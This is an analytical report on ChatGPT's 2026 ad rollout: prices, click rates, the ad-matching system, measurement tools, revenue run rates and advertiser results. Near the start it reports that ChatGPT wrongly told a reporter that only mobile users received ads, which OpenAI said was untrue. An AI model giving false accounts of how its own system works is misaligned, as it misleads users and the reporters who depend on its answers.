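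OpenAI itself still had to process the chats, because even keeping ads away from a conversation about depression requires software that recognizes the topic. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned over the ads that week and called the conversation logs "an archive of human candor" in the New York Times.

When an AdExchanger reporter asked ChatGPT why no ads were appearing, it replied that only mobile users got them. An OpenAI spokesperson said this was untrue.

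### The answer independence rule

In both January and February, OpenAI said that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that "answers are optimized based on what's most helpful to you." It also promised to label ads and keep them visually separate from the answer. On launch day, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would not accept money to influence an answer.

The rule bars ads from shaping the answer, but lets the subject of the conversation help decide which ad appears. The card can also promote a mattress that the answer above it left out or advised against.

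This may make the ads less effective. Alex Yip of AppsFlyer, a company that measures advertising, told AdExchanger that an advertised product might not appeal to users once ChatGPT had named the best options and prices, and suggested that advertisers offer a discount. If Yip is right, a low click rate is partly a result of keeping the rule.

OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep it anyway. Altman said in October 2025 that trust in ChatGPT "would fall precipitously" if the company ever gave users less than its best answer, though trust would fall only if people noticed. An outsider could look for a violation by asking the same question many times from accounts with and without ads. This test might detect that an ad had changed the answer above it, but not a change that OpenAI made for all accounts.

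### What advertisers paid and what they got

OpenAI charged about $60 per thousand impressions (CPM) and required advertisers to commit at least $200,000, enough for about 3.3 million impressions. PPC Land put the price at more than three times Meta's. Mindgruve (2026), a marketing agency that took part, says OpenAI first looked for advertisers willing to spend $1 million.

Early participants included Target, Ford, Adobe and the agency groups WPP, Omnicom and Dentsu. But Phillip Thune, Adthena's chief executive, told AdExchanger that most of the Adthena clients OpenAI approached declined. They objected to the cost, the lack of data on chatbot ads, and having no assurance about where their ads would appear. The companies that did join could afford an expensive experiment, so their results may not apply to smaller advertisers.

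Advertisers got little information for their money. OpenAI sent weekly spreadsheets with figures such as impressions and clicks, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI tests Ads Manager as ChatGPT ad business takes shape*. Buyers had to place orders through phone calls, emails and more spreadsheets, according to The Information, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *First ChatGPT Ads Share Little Data To Advertisers* (2026).

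The test also had no conversion pixel, a piece of code on an advertiser's website that records whether someone who clicked an ad then bought something. An agency executive told Digiday that OpenAI had advised clients not to use money from their search budgets. Digiday's *‘Maybe ChatGPT is a different kind of a place’* explains the advice by saying that advertisers expect proof that search ads work, and that ChatGPT would have compared poorly with Google.

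According to PPC Land, participants could not discuss prices or results publicly and needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything about the test. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from anonymous buyers, companies that sell data or advice, and OpenAI.

### A slow start

ChatGPT showed very few ads in the first weeks. Around February 20, Adthena checked more than 500 prompts and found ads in about 0.8% of the responses, PPC Land reported. The first ad it found was for Expedia, under an answer about the best way to book a weekend away, according to Adthena's *ChatGPT Ads*. Sensor Tower, a research firm, estimated that ads reached 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users at the start of March and 5% by mid-March, according to CNBC. In late March, OpenAI said that about 85% of users were eligible to see ads but that fewer than 20% saw one on a given day.

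As a result, some advertisers could not spend what they had committed. Adthena told Campaign Asia that one large advertiser had used only 3% of a $250,000 budget, or $7,500, after several weeks. At a CPM of $60, that would buy 125,000 impressions. A click rate of 0.91% would then yield about 1,100 clicks, and if 2% of those clicks led to a purchase, the advertiser would have just over 20 sales to learn from.

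OpenAI told CNBC that it was going slowly on purpose, to refine the experience for users first. Advertisers were due to get their unspent money back, but they couldn't use it elsewhere that quarter.

Faulty reporting made the results even harder to judge. In March OpenAI began giving some partners a dashboard called Ads Manager, but Adthena said a fault kept advertisers from seeing their own data. Two agency executives told The Information that they had not been able to prove any measurable business outcome for their clients. With so few ads and no record of purchases, they probably could not have proved one even if the ads worked well.

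PPC Land contrasted two conversion figures from the same period, but neither measures the ads' performance. Criteo, the first ad technology company to join the test, found that visitors from AI assistants to 500 retailers converted at about 1.5 times the rate of visitors from other referral sources. It collected that data in February, before it joined on March 2, so most of those visitors presumably followed unpaid links. Walmart compared checkout methods and reported that products sold directly inside ChatGPT converted at a third of the rate of products that required a click through to its site.

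### Why 0.91% looked bad and 0.68% looked good

Adthena's 0.91% was the first click-through rate to become widely known, and the trade press treated it as a disappointment. In early May, Similarweb published a lower figure, 0.68%, and Search Engine Land responded with an article titled *ChatGPT ads show strong early CTRs*.

| | Adthena | Similarweb | Mindgruve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTR | 0.91% | 0.68% overall, 0.50% for the median brand | "Just above 1%" |
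| Sample | One client | Ads seen by a panel of users | The agency's own clients |
| Period | Reported in March | March 30 to April 13 | February to April |
| Publicized comparison | Google search, 6.4% | Display, 0.35%; podcasts, 0.5% to 1% | None |
| What the company sells | Data on search ads | Data on web traffic and ads | Marketing services |

The dates and the median for Similarweb come from jc-aiwiki, a website with detailed notes on the company's slides. According to those notes, a quarter of brands had a CTR of 1.00% or more. Adthena's client had a CTR of 0.91%, which seemed disappointing but was higher than that of most brands in Similarweb's seemingly encouraging data.

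The difference in tone comes mostly from the choice of baseline. Similarweb's slides also listed a benchmark of 3% to 5% for search ads, roughly four to seven times ChatGPT's overall rate and not far from Adthena's sevenfold gap. Similarweb's X post promoting the data, reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, left out that benchmark.

Both baselines are imperfect. People usually search Google to go to another site, while many ChatGPT users already have their answer when they reach the ad. Doubling the display rate is a modest achievement, because OpenAI picks ads to suit the conversation, while a display ad may have nothing to do with the page around it.

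It was also expensive. At a CPM of $60, a CTR of 0.68% works out to $8.82 a click. A display ad with a CTR of 0.35% and a CPM of $2.50, a typical desktop price in 2024, costs $0.71 a click. ChatGPT's ads got twice the click rate at about twelve times the cost per click. (Similarweb's slides give an implied price of $12 a click for ChatGPT, which matches a CPM of $60 and the median brand's CTR of 0.50%.)

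Similarweb's overall rate is higher than its median because brands with more impressions count for more in the overall rate. For example, if one brand has 60,000 impressions and a CTR of 0.80%, and two others have 20,000 impressions each and a CTR of 0.50%, the overall rate is 0.68% and the median is 0.50%.

Adthena's data comes from a single client, whose product or ad wording could make its results differ from the average. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap with search, because even 5,000 impressions would produce 320 clicks at a CTR of 6.4% and about 45 at 0.91%. Mindgruve's sample probably favors the format, because the agency prioritized clients whose websites were already converting unpaid visitors from ChatGPT.

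Timing may also have affected the results. Search Engine Land warned that people may click on new kinds of ads because they are new, and that early results often look better than later ones. Similarweb's later analysis, *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search*, put the CTR at 0.50% and this time called it low compared with Google's search ads. If this is an overall rate, like the earlier 0.68%, the CTR had fallen by about a quarter.

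Both data companies gain from attention to these figures. Adthena cites the 0.91% rate on a page that invites advertisers to join a waiting list for its ChatGPT ad data, and argues that the low rate makes "precise measurement vital". PPC Land pointed out that Similarweb describes a lack of measurement and sells a product that addresses it.

Similarweb also reported that 46% of users who began a chat with no commercial intent showed signs of wanting to buy by the time an ad appeared, and concluded that conversations with AI generate intent. But the figure covers only chats with ads, and OpenAI looks for chats that match something an advertiser sells. Suppose 1,000 chats begin with no commercial intent and 30 of them later contain signs of wanting to buy. If OpenAI shows ads in 23 of those 30 and in 27 of the others, 46% of the chats with ads contain those signs, compared with 3% of all the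 chats.

### The $100 million run rate

On March 26, an OpenAI spokesperson said the test had passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of launch, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). That is about $1.9 million a week, which would total about $11.5 million over six weeks if OpenAI had earned at that rate from the first day. OpenAI showed very few ads in February, so the true amount was probably much lower.

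Some later reports blurred the distinction. In May, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) cited Reuters as suggesting that OpenAI had "banked over $100 million in revenue" in six weeks. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had called the figure "annual recurring revenue". That term normally describes subscriptions, which continue until the customer cancels, whereas advertisers in a test have not agreed to keep paying.

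The rate is consistent with other evidence on how many ads OpenAI was showing. At a CPM of $60, $8.3 million buys about 139 million impressions a month, or 4.6 million a day. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain* puts ChatGPT's US users at 94.7 million, so the ads would reach about 5% of them a day if each impression went to a different person. Sensor Tower's estimate for mobile users in mid-March was also 5%.

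OpenAI had more than 600 advertisers by then, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's US Ad Pilot Exceeds $100 Million In Annualized Revenue* (2026). If each had committed $200,000, their orders would have totaled $120 million, and filling them between February 9 and the end of March would have produced annualized revenue of almost $900 million. The reported rate works out to less than $14,000 a month per advertiser. Many of the 600 may have joined late or on smaller terms, but the gap is also consistent with the accounts of budgets that OpenAI could not spend.

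So many sign-ups show that companies were willing to pay to test the ads, but not what they learned from the test. Advertisers made a minimum commitment before seeing any results, and some of the money came from funds for trying new formats, according to CNBC. The spokesperson also said that nearly 80% of small and medium-sized businesses had signaled interest in the ads, which they could do without spending anything.

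Renewals would be better evidence, especially if advertisers could choose how much to spend. OpenAI did not publish a renewal rate, but EMARKETER reported that the company extended the test beyond April and asked advertisers for insertion orders, which are agreements on dates, terms and spending. OpenAI also announced an expansion to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, citing steady trust measures and the small share of ads that users dismissed.

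Axios reported in April that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026. A full year at the March rate would bring in 4% of that.

### The fall in price

OpenAI soon showed more ads. LLMrefs' *ChatGPT ads now appear in nearly 20% of US responses* reported ads in 1.9% of sampled responses in late March, 11.3% in early April and 19.6% in its latest count. Yet Similarweb's panel saw ads in only 1.5% of ChatGPT conversations between March 30 and April 13. The difference may come from the samples, since prompts that a company chooses to track probably mention products more often than ordinary chats do, and a panel of real users can include subscribers who never see ads.

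As the number of ads rose, OpenAI and its partners offered lower prices.

| Date in 2026 | Price | Minimum commitment |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | CPM of about $60 | $200,000 |
| March 27 | CPM as low as $15, in an offer by the ad-buying platform StackAdapt | Not reported |
| Mid-April | CPM as low as $25 in some cases, or bids of $3 to $5 a click | $50,000 |
| May 5 | Bids by impression or click | None |

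The March and April prices come from The Next Web, which drew on a leaked StackAdapt presentation and reporting by The Information. At $15 per thousand impressions, a brand with a click-through rate of 0.68% would pay $2.21 a click, a quarter of what it would have paid at launch.

The fall in prices is weak evidence against exceptional results, because if the early advertisers had seen very strong sales, some of them would presumably have bid to keep their places. It does not prove that the ads performed badly, since OpenAI also had more ads to sell. In February it had few and could reserve them for companies that wanted to be first. Once it had many more, it needed buyers who would compare its prices with those of Google and Meta.

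Asad Awan, who leads monetization at OpenAI, told Digiday that with click billing, showing an irrelevant ad was "our risk to take", and described the click as "the outcome" that advertisers get. But an advertiser that wants sales still pays for each click, whether or not it leads to a purchase.

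## ChatGPT ads open to all advertisers, May to December 2026

On May 5, 2026, OpenAI opened a beta version of Ads Manager that let US businesses buy ChatGPT ads without a sales team or an agency. Some partners had used the dashboard since March to view their results. Businesses with access could now enter payment details, set a budget and a bid, upload an ad and start a campaign. OpenAI had also dropped the minimum commitment, so a bakery could spend $100 to test whether the ads brought in customers.

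### Buying without a sales team

In March, OpenAI was asking advertisers to commit for two months at a time, according to The Keyword (2026). In Ads Manager, advertisers set their own budget and how fast to spend it. OpenAI said it was opening the tool gradually, but Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* reported the same week that US advertisers of all sizes could use it, except those in restricted categories.

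Digiday also reported that US ads could now reach logged-out users. In February OpenAI had limited the test to logged-in adults. According to its help page, OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to users under 18, but it cannot check the account of someone who is logged out.

Advertisers choose one of three goals for a campaign, and the goal affects who sees the ad as well as how they pay.

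| Goal | What the advertiser pays for | What the system looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Impressions | Suitable places to show the ad |
| Clicks | Valid clicks | People likely to click |
| Conversions | Valid clicks, under click billing | People likely to take a chosen action, such as a purchase |

For example, a language school might attract many clicks from people who are curious about Icelandic but never sign up for a course. A clicks campaign would keep showing ads to people like them, while a conversions campaign should eventually stop. OpenAI said that click and outcome bidding accounted for most campaigns by the end of August. A few large brands paying by the impression could still provide much of the revenue, since this is a share of campaigns, not of spending.

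Large advertisers can still buy through agencies or advertising software. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon starts selling ads inside ChatGPT to its own advertisers* that Amazon began a US pilot in September that lets its own advertisers place ads in ChatGPT. The pilot gives Amazon a role in selling ads on ChatGPT, even though Amazon and OpenAI compete to answer shoppers' questions.

These partners handle budgets and bids, but OpenAI decides where every ad appears. OpenAI's Asad Awan told aiadeconomy in *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* that OpenAI has to do the matching itself because it doesn't share conversations with advertisers.

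### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI described its ad system in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* outlined the main stages. Suppose a shop sells studded bicycle tires, and someone in Minneapolis asks ChatGPT how to keep cycling to work in January.

1. **The shop describes its audience.** It writes an ad and a context hint, a plain-language description of the conversations in which the ad should appear, such as "people who want to cycle through snow and ice".
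2. **The system searches for possible ads.** It turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then looks for ads whose numbers are near those of the conversation.
3. **A language model nominates candidates.** OpenAI has given this model extra training for the job. It reads the chat and might prefer studded tires to a racing bike, although both are about cycling.
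4. **The system checks the candidates.** It assesses relevance and likely engagement, applies the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, and removes duplicates. It also checks budgets, so if the tire shop has spent its money for the day, its ad drops out here.
5. **An auction picks the winner and sets the price.**
6. **ChatGPT shows the ad below the answer.** A last check can block an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

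The search in the second step is approximate. It doesn't compare the conversation with every ad, which saves time but means it can miss a good match.

Unlike with a keyword in a search campaign, the cyclist doesn't have to use any of the words in a context hint, and using all of them wouldn't guarantee that the ad appears. The system also reads the ad's title, text and landing page, so the ad's wording affects which conversations it matches. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* therefore recommends writing many different ads for each product. An ad about grip on ice might match different conversations from one about getting to work on time.

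That guide also requires advertisers to let two of OpenAI's crawlers read their landing pages. One is for ads, and the other is OAI-SearchBot, which, judging by its name, gathers pages for ChatGPT's search feature. A shop that had blocked OAI-SearchBot would have to unblock it on those pages before advertising, and ChatGPT might then cite them in unpaid answers. Buying ads could therefore make a recommendation more likely, even though OpenAI wouldn't be selling it.

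The introduction to the ad resembles Microsoft's ad voice. Advertisers don't write the introduction, which limits how far they can exaggerate. But even a neutral sentence connecting tires to the user's icy commute could make the ad more persuasive than the card alone.

### What relevance does to the price

OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page how it calculates an ad's relevance. If its auction follows the textbook formula, an advertiser with a more relevant ad pays less for each click.

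Suppose the tire shop bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.6, and the runner-up has a score of 1.8. The shop's score is 4 × 0.6, or 2.4, so it wins and pays 1.8 / 0.6, or $3. If it writes a better ad and its relevance rises to 0.9, it pays 1.8 / 0.9, or $2. Small advertisers can make up for low bids with specific ads. The OpenAI help page doesn't list a relevance score among the reported figures, so advertisers have to judge their progress from clicks and prices.

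Click billing gives OpenAI its own financial reason to show relevant ads, because an irrelevant ad would take up space and bring in little money, even with a high bid. An advertiser that pays $4 a click and gets five clicks per thousand impressions brings in $20, while one that pays $3 and gets ten clicks brings in $30.

### Separate systems and the same screen

The models and code that choose ads are separate from those that write ChatGPT's answers, according to EconoTimes. If the ad system fails, the user still gets an answer on time. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets the conversation and runs the auction, but EconoTimes reports that an auction tool, not the model, sets the placement and price.

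This design supports OpenAI's answer independence rule, because the winning bid has no obvious way to affect the answer above it. But separate code doesn't rule out slower influence. A company that earns money from shopping questions could train its main model to discuss products more often, without connecting that model to the ad system. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that it has done so.

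In April, an outside technical study of the data that ChatGPT sends to a user's browser found that ads arrive in the same stream as the text of the answer, according to a summary by AI Beat (2026). The ads and answers could still come from separate systems, since separate systems can send their output through one connection.

The same study found that the ads' images come from OpenAI's servers, so an advertiser's server receives no request when its image appears and can't use one to record who saw it. This helps protect users' privacy but leaves advertisers without their own count of impressions. They can compare OpenAI's count of clicks with visits to their sites, but they have to trust its count of impressions, which is used to calculate the click-through rate (CTR).

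### The pixel and the Conversions API

Shortly before Ads Manager opened, OpenAI introduced two tools for recording what people buy after clicking an ad. The first is the pixel that advertisers lacked in February. When the cyclist clicks the ad and orders tires, the pixel on the shop's confirmation page reports the purchase to OpenAI from the cyclist's browser.

The cyclist's browser can block that report, for example with an ad blocker. The second tool, the Conversions API, sends the information from the shop's server instead. OpenAI's developer page *Ads* describes this route as more reliable. A shop that uses both tools has to make sure each order is counted only once.

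Advertisers get totals for impressions, clicks, spend and conversions, along with the click rate and average prices. Impressions and clicks update about every 15 minutes, whereas in February advertisers got weekly spreadsheets. Spending figures can lag by seven or eight hours, so advertisers may be charged for clicks that initially show a cost of zero.

OpenAI's reports are also more useful than those Microsoft and Google provide for their assistants. Advertisers buy ChatGPT ads separately, so the results aren't combined with those for ordinary search ads.

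Advertisers still don't learn which conversations led to their clicks. If the tire shop gets 300 clicks and no orders, it can't see whether its ad appeared in chats about repairing children's bikes. It could split its budget between two ad groups, one with a context hint about commuting and the other with a hint about winter racing, and compare their results. The comparison would be rough, because the hints don't strictly control where the ads appear.

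OpenAI learns more than the shop does because it has data on the conversation, the click and now the purchase. OpenAI says these signals help it match ads better. In its May announcement, it did not say whether purchases reported by one shop also help it target ads for that shop's competitors.

The purchase data should improve reported results over time, but some of the improvement may come from showing ads to people who were about to buy anyway.

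In October OpenAI made this information easier to send by connecting its ads to Hightouch, Tealium and LiveRamp, three companies that manage customer data, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Shops that already keep their sales records with one of these companies don't have to build their own connection.

### Product feeds and customer lists

With a product feed, a shop gives OpenAI its catalog instead of writing an ad for each item. *How ChatGPT Ads Work*, a guide from the marketing agency Top Growth Marketing, says these campaigns generate the ads automatically. A hardware store with 8,000 products could then show someone repairing a cupboard an ad for a particular hinge, even if that hinge sells only twice a year and the store would be unlikely to write an ad for it by hand.

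OpenAI has also added targeting by location and by custom audience. It mentioned custom audiences in its August announcement but didn't define them. On other ad platforms, the term usually means a list of people that the advertiser supplies, such as its past customers.

An advertiser's results can depend on whether it uses a customer list to target those customers or exclude them. Suppose 300 of a pet food company's 1,000 regular customers reorder every month. If the company shows ChatGPT ads only to regulars, it could report many sales to people who would have reordered anyway. If it excludes regulars, it will probably report fewer sales, but more of those sales will come from new customers. The second campaign could be worth more to the company despite a lower return on ad spend (ROAS).

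### Images and sponsored agents

OpenAI announced image ads on October 5 in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) and planned to begin testing them later that month with a first group of US advertisers. Its sample screens show product pictures from a shop named Heirloom Grocery, with a button marked "Learn more". OpenAI says it labels the ads and keeps them separate from the picture the user asked for.

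People waiting for a picture have little else to look at, so they may notice these ads more than a card below a long answer. But they may be less likely to click, because they asked for a picture rather than shopping advice. The average click rate across both formats could therefore fall even if the original cards perform as well as before. For example, if cards have a click rate of 0.8% and image ads have one of 0.2%, an advertiser that splits its impressions equally between them would see an average of 0.5%.

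On September 16, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, a format further removed from the original ad card. Someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business pays for. For example, a cyclist could ask a tire shop's agent whether the tires fit a particular wheel.

A sponsored agent represents a business that wants to sell tires, so the answer independence rule doesn't make it impartial. Because users talk to it in much the same way as they talk to ChatGPT, they need to see the label throughout the conversation, not only on the card they clicked, to remember the difference. A click also means something different in this format, because it can now lead to another chat before the user visits a shop.

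OpenAI made ads easier to produce at the same time. Advertisers can create them with a few prompts in ChatGPT Work or with AI tools in Ads Manager. Businesses can also manage their ads from software they already use, through connections to Shopify, which runs online shops, and HubSpot, which stores customer records. The system rewards having many different ads, so these tools probably help small businesses most, because they have nobody to write dozens of versions.

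OpenAI lets some advertisers supply Negative Phrases to keep their ads out of particular contexts. An airline, for example, might use them to avoid conversations about plane crashes. OpenAI is also developing pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, two companies that check whether ads appear beside suitable material.

### From one country to 89

OpenAI brought ChatGPT ads to a few countries at a time in the spring, then expanded much faster. In May it announced tests in the United Kingdom, Brazil, Japan, South Korea and Mexico, in addition to the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It added 31 countries in August (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026) and seven markets in September (*ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*).

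| Date in 2026 | Countries | Advertisers | Annualized run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | United States | More than 600 | Over $100 million |
| August 31 | Over 40 | "Tens of thousands" | $1 billion |
| September 24 | 63 | Not reported | Over $1 billion |
| October 21 | 89 | Over 100,000 since launch | No newer figure |

The September count comes from Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, and the October row comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gave the October total as 83, up from 63, but 63 plus 26 is 89, so 83 is probably an error.

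Fourteen of the 26 new countries are in Latin America, and the others include Nigeria, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Pakistan, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. Adding a country may add little revenue, because advertisers pay far less to reach people in some markets than in others. OpenAI said in August that a growing share of revenue came from advertisers outside the United States, but it did not say how much.

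OpenAI said that over 100,000 advertisers "have run campaigns" since launch, a total that includes any that spent a small amount once and never returned. The Information compared this with 20,000 advertisers in late August. If the August figure counted only current advertisers, the number of active ones grew less than fivefold.

Partners may also have brought in many advertisers at once. Criteo alone had about 17,000 clients when it joined the test in March, according to PPC Land.

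Spending per advertiser has probably fallen since March, when it was just under $14,000 a month. At the August rate, 20,000 advertisers would have spent an average of about $4,200 a month. A self-serve tool should bring in advertisers with smaller budgets, so the lower average doesn't mean that the early advertisers cut their spending.

### How much money OpenAI received

OpenAI said ChatGPT ads reached a run rate of $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month, less than 200 days after launch, which means by late August. It did not say whether it calculated the rate from a month, a week or a day of revenue, which affects the figure when revenue is growing fast.

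The amount OpenAI actually received was much smaller than $1 billion. It can be estimated from the two published run rates by assuming that revenue grew by the same percentage every day between them:

revenue received = (later rate − earlier rate) × years between them / ln(later rate / earlier rate)

The period from March 26 to August 31 is 158 days, or 0.433 years. The estimate is therefore ($1,000 million − $100 million) × 0.433 / ln(10), or about $170 million, where ln is the natural logarithm.

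| Period | Estimated run rate at the end | Estimated revenue received |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 to April 30 | $167 million | $13 million |
| May | $262 million | $18 million |
| June | $405 million | $27 million |
| July | $636 million | $43 million |
| August | $1 billion | $68 million |

On this estimate, OpenAI had not yet received $83 million in any single month, because the rate reached $1 billion only at the end of August.

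Other statements by OpenAI suggest that revenue grew faster in the spring and more slowly in August. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* reported that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told investors in early August that the run rate was approaching $1 billion. A 25% rise would bring the run rate to $1 billion if it was $800 million at the start of the month. OpenAI would then have received about $190 million between late March and the end of August, though neither the $800 million nor the $190 million is a reported figure.

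OpenAI's August announcement also doesn't mention advertising credits, the free ad spending that sellers often give new customers. Ads bought with credits bring in no money, so including them would make the run rate too high.

### The targets for 2026 and 2030

OpenAI is very unlikely to reach its target of $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026. By the end of August it had probably taken in about $200 million, including revenue from the first weeks of the test. To reach the target, it would need another $2.3 billion in four months, or $575 million a month, about seven times the August rate.

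If revenue had stayed at $83 million a month, the year's total would be a little over $500 million. If it had kept growing as fast as it did between March and August, the total would be about $1.1 billion, still less than half the target. At that growth rate, however, the annualized run rate would have passed $2.5 billion in early November, so OpenAI could truthfully announce that rate while receiving far less in the calendar year.

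OpenAI still had unsold ad space in the autumn. On November 2, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* cited three people familiar with deals to bring in more buyers through the two advertising software companies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* quoted OpenAI's explanation that the partnerships fit the way advertisers already work. The deals could serve both purposes. With unused space, OpenAI could earn more without showing ads in more kinds of conversation, but advertisers have little reason to raise their bids.

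OpenAI's target for 2030 is $100 billion in annual ad revenue. Even if it met its 2026 target, revenue would have to grow 2.5-fold every year for four years to reach that. If 2026 revenue were $500 million, it would have to nearly quadruple every year. AdExchanger pointed out that Meta took 17 years to pass $100 billion in annual ad revenue.

WPP Media also forecasts $100 billion for 2030, according to Axios, but that figure covers all generative AI ads worldwide. For both forecasts to be right, OpenAI would have to take the entire market, leaving nothing for Google, Microsoft or Amazon. WPP Media's forecast isn't fully independent, since its parent company buys ChatGPT ads for clients and gains if those clients decide the ads are worth buying.

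OpenAI would also have to earn far more from each weekly user than the roughly $1 a year implied by the August run rate. Earning $100 billion from October's 1.2 billion users would require about $83 from each, and that average includes subscribers who never see an ad.

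## What advertisers reported from ChatGPT campaigns, May to November 2026

To come near its revenue targets, OpenAI needs advertisers to keep buying after their first campaign. It has published success stories from a few advertisers. Agencies and other companies have described their own tests, most of which produced few or no customers.

### The examples OpenAI chose

When OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate on August 31, it cited two unnamed companies. One was the online shop with a threefold return on ad spend (ROAS) over 28 days. The other was a technology partner that found more than 80% of the traffic from ChatGPT ads came from new customers.

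The shop was probably Newegg, which sells computer parts, because OpenAI's *Newegg reaches PC builders with product feed ads* reports the same return over the same number of days. It also reports that a campaign for a two-week sale returned seven times its cost. OpenAI did not disclose Newegg's spending, the number of orders or the attribution rule.

A threefold return may not be enough for a shop like this, since OpenAI notes that electronics can be a "thin-margin business". If a shop keeps 12 cents of each dollar of sales after paying its suppliers, it needs about $8.30 in sales per dollar of advertising (1 / 0.12) to cover the cost of its ads. Even the sevenfold return would fall short of that, unless the new buyers bought again.

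The 80% figure describes traffic, so it includes people who left without buying anything. *Our First 30 Days with ChatGPT Ads* (Shomo) reports that at Windmill Strategy, a marketing agency, every visitor from ChatGPT ads was new to the site and none filled in a contact form. OpenAI didn't say what share of the partner's traffic from other ads was new.

Jotform, which makes online forms, turned more than 10% of its ad clicks into sign-ups in July, and each sign-up cost about 30% less than on paid search, according to OpenAI's *Jotform builds a new discovery and acquisition playbook*. The sample ad offers a free form, so people can sign up without paying. OpenAI did not report how many people signed up or how many became paying customers.

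Stream, which sells chat and video tools to software developers, spent roughly $10,000 on ChatGPT ads between June and August and was credited with about $20,000 in revenue, a return on ad spend (ROAS) of about 2, according to OpenAI's *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline*. That revenue could come from one or two business customers. More than 70% of Stream's ChatGPT ad clicks became visits to its site, compared with less than 10% on the other channels it tested. Ad clicks normally open the advertiser's page, so a rate below 10% suggests accidental clicks or faulty tracking on those channels. ChatGPT ads could exceed that rate without performing very well.

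In October, OpenAI published results from measurement companies it works with. One company found that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per customer on ChatGPT than on paid search overall, according to Lapis' *What Is a Good Conversion Rate for ChatGPT Ads in 2026?* (2026). Lapis, which sells ChatGPT ad campaigns, warns that OpenAI and its partners chose these examples. If OpenAI had 20,000 advertisers and only 1% did well, it could still choose from 200 success stories.

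### Clicks without customers

Advertisers that OpenAI had not selected reported much weaker results. SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking search results, ran three campaigns in June and stopped before spending its full budget (Deda, 2026, *How to advertise on ChatGPT*). The marketing agency Workshop Digital advertised its own services (Brown, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads: What We Learned From Our First B2B Test*), as did Grow My Ads, an agency that manages Google campaigns (LeClear, 2026, *Should You Advertise on ChatGPT?*). The agency GrowthLine described a client's campaign in Localogy's *ChatGPT Ads: High Potential, Low Performance* (2026), and the Canadian agency Choice OMG gave its figures to MediaPost in August.

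| Campaign | Spend | Impressions | Clicks | Average CPC | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE Ranking | About $4,000 | 97,131 | 1,263 | $3.16 | "Almost no sign-ups" |
| Workshop Digital | $2,319 | 69,630 | 739 | $3.14 | No qualified leads |
| GrowthLine's client | $2,550 | Over 46,000 | 314 | $8.12 | One lead |
| Windmill Strategy | $1,470 | 39,284 | 259 | $5.68 | No conversions |
| Grow My Ads | About $1,200 | About 10,000 | 92 | $13 | No conversions |
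| Choice OMG | $415 | Nearly 9,000 | 60 | About $7 | No buyers |

(SE Ranking's spend and Grow My Ads' impressions are calculated from their other figures.)

A lead is a possible customer who has shown interest, for example by filling in a form. A qualified lead is one that the seller considers worth pursuing.

In the same MediaPost report, Nicholas Verity of Cleverly, an agency that finds leads for other businesses, said OpenAI counted 57 clicks on its ads while Google Analytics showed fewer than 20 visits and no conversions. If Google Analytics was right, Cleverly paid almost three times its reported cost per click for each visit. But a tracking fault could explain the gap. When Grow My Ads added tracking tags to a web address, the ad broke. After the agency removed the tags, Google Analytics listed visitors from ChatGPT as having come directly to the site.

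The ads may also have drawn clicks from people the advertisers weren't trying to reach. Floyd Blaikie's team spent about 7,000 Canadian dollars on a campaign aimed at businesses, then used software to identify the companies that visitors came from. Only five of the 146 companies matched the customers the team wanted, according to Search Engine Journal's *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads, Advertisers Still Don’t Know What ‘Good’ Looks Like*.

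Several of these advertisers blame OpenAI's rule that only people on the Free and Go plans see ads. An agency owner who uses ChatGPT all day may well pay for a plan without ads, so SE Ranking's best prospects would be the least likely to see its campaign. This is plausible, but none of the advertisers could check which plans their prospects used.

The tools available at the time may also have contributed. SE Ranking and Windmill Strategy had to optimize for clicks because they could not yet optimize for conversions. AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reported that conversion-optimized campaigns became available on August 3, after several of these tests had ended.

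### A campaign that brought in sales

The agency Common Thread Collective reported favorable results from advertising an online shop that sells expensive products. It raised the shop's spending from $7 a day to more than $1,000 a day over about a month. Search Engine Journal reported a total spend of $9,620, an average cost per click of $4.41, a click-through rate of 0.94%, and $19,000 to $38,000 in revenue credited to the ads, depending on the attribution rule.

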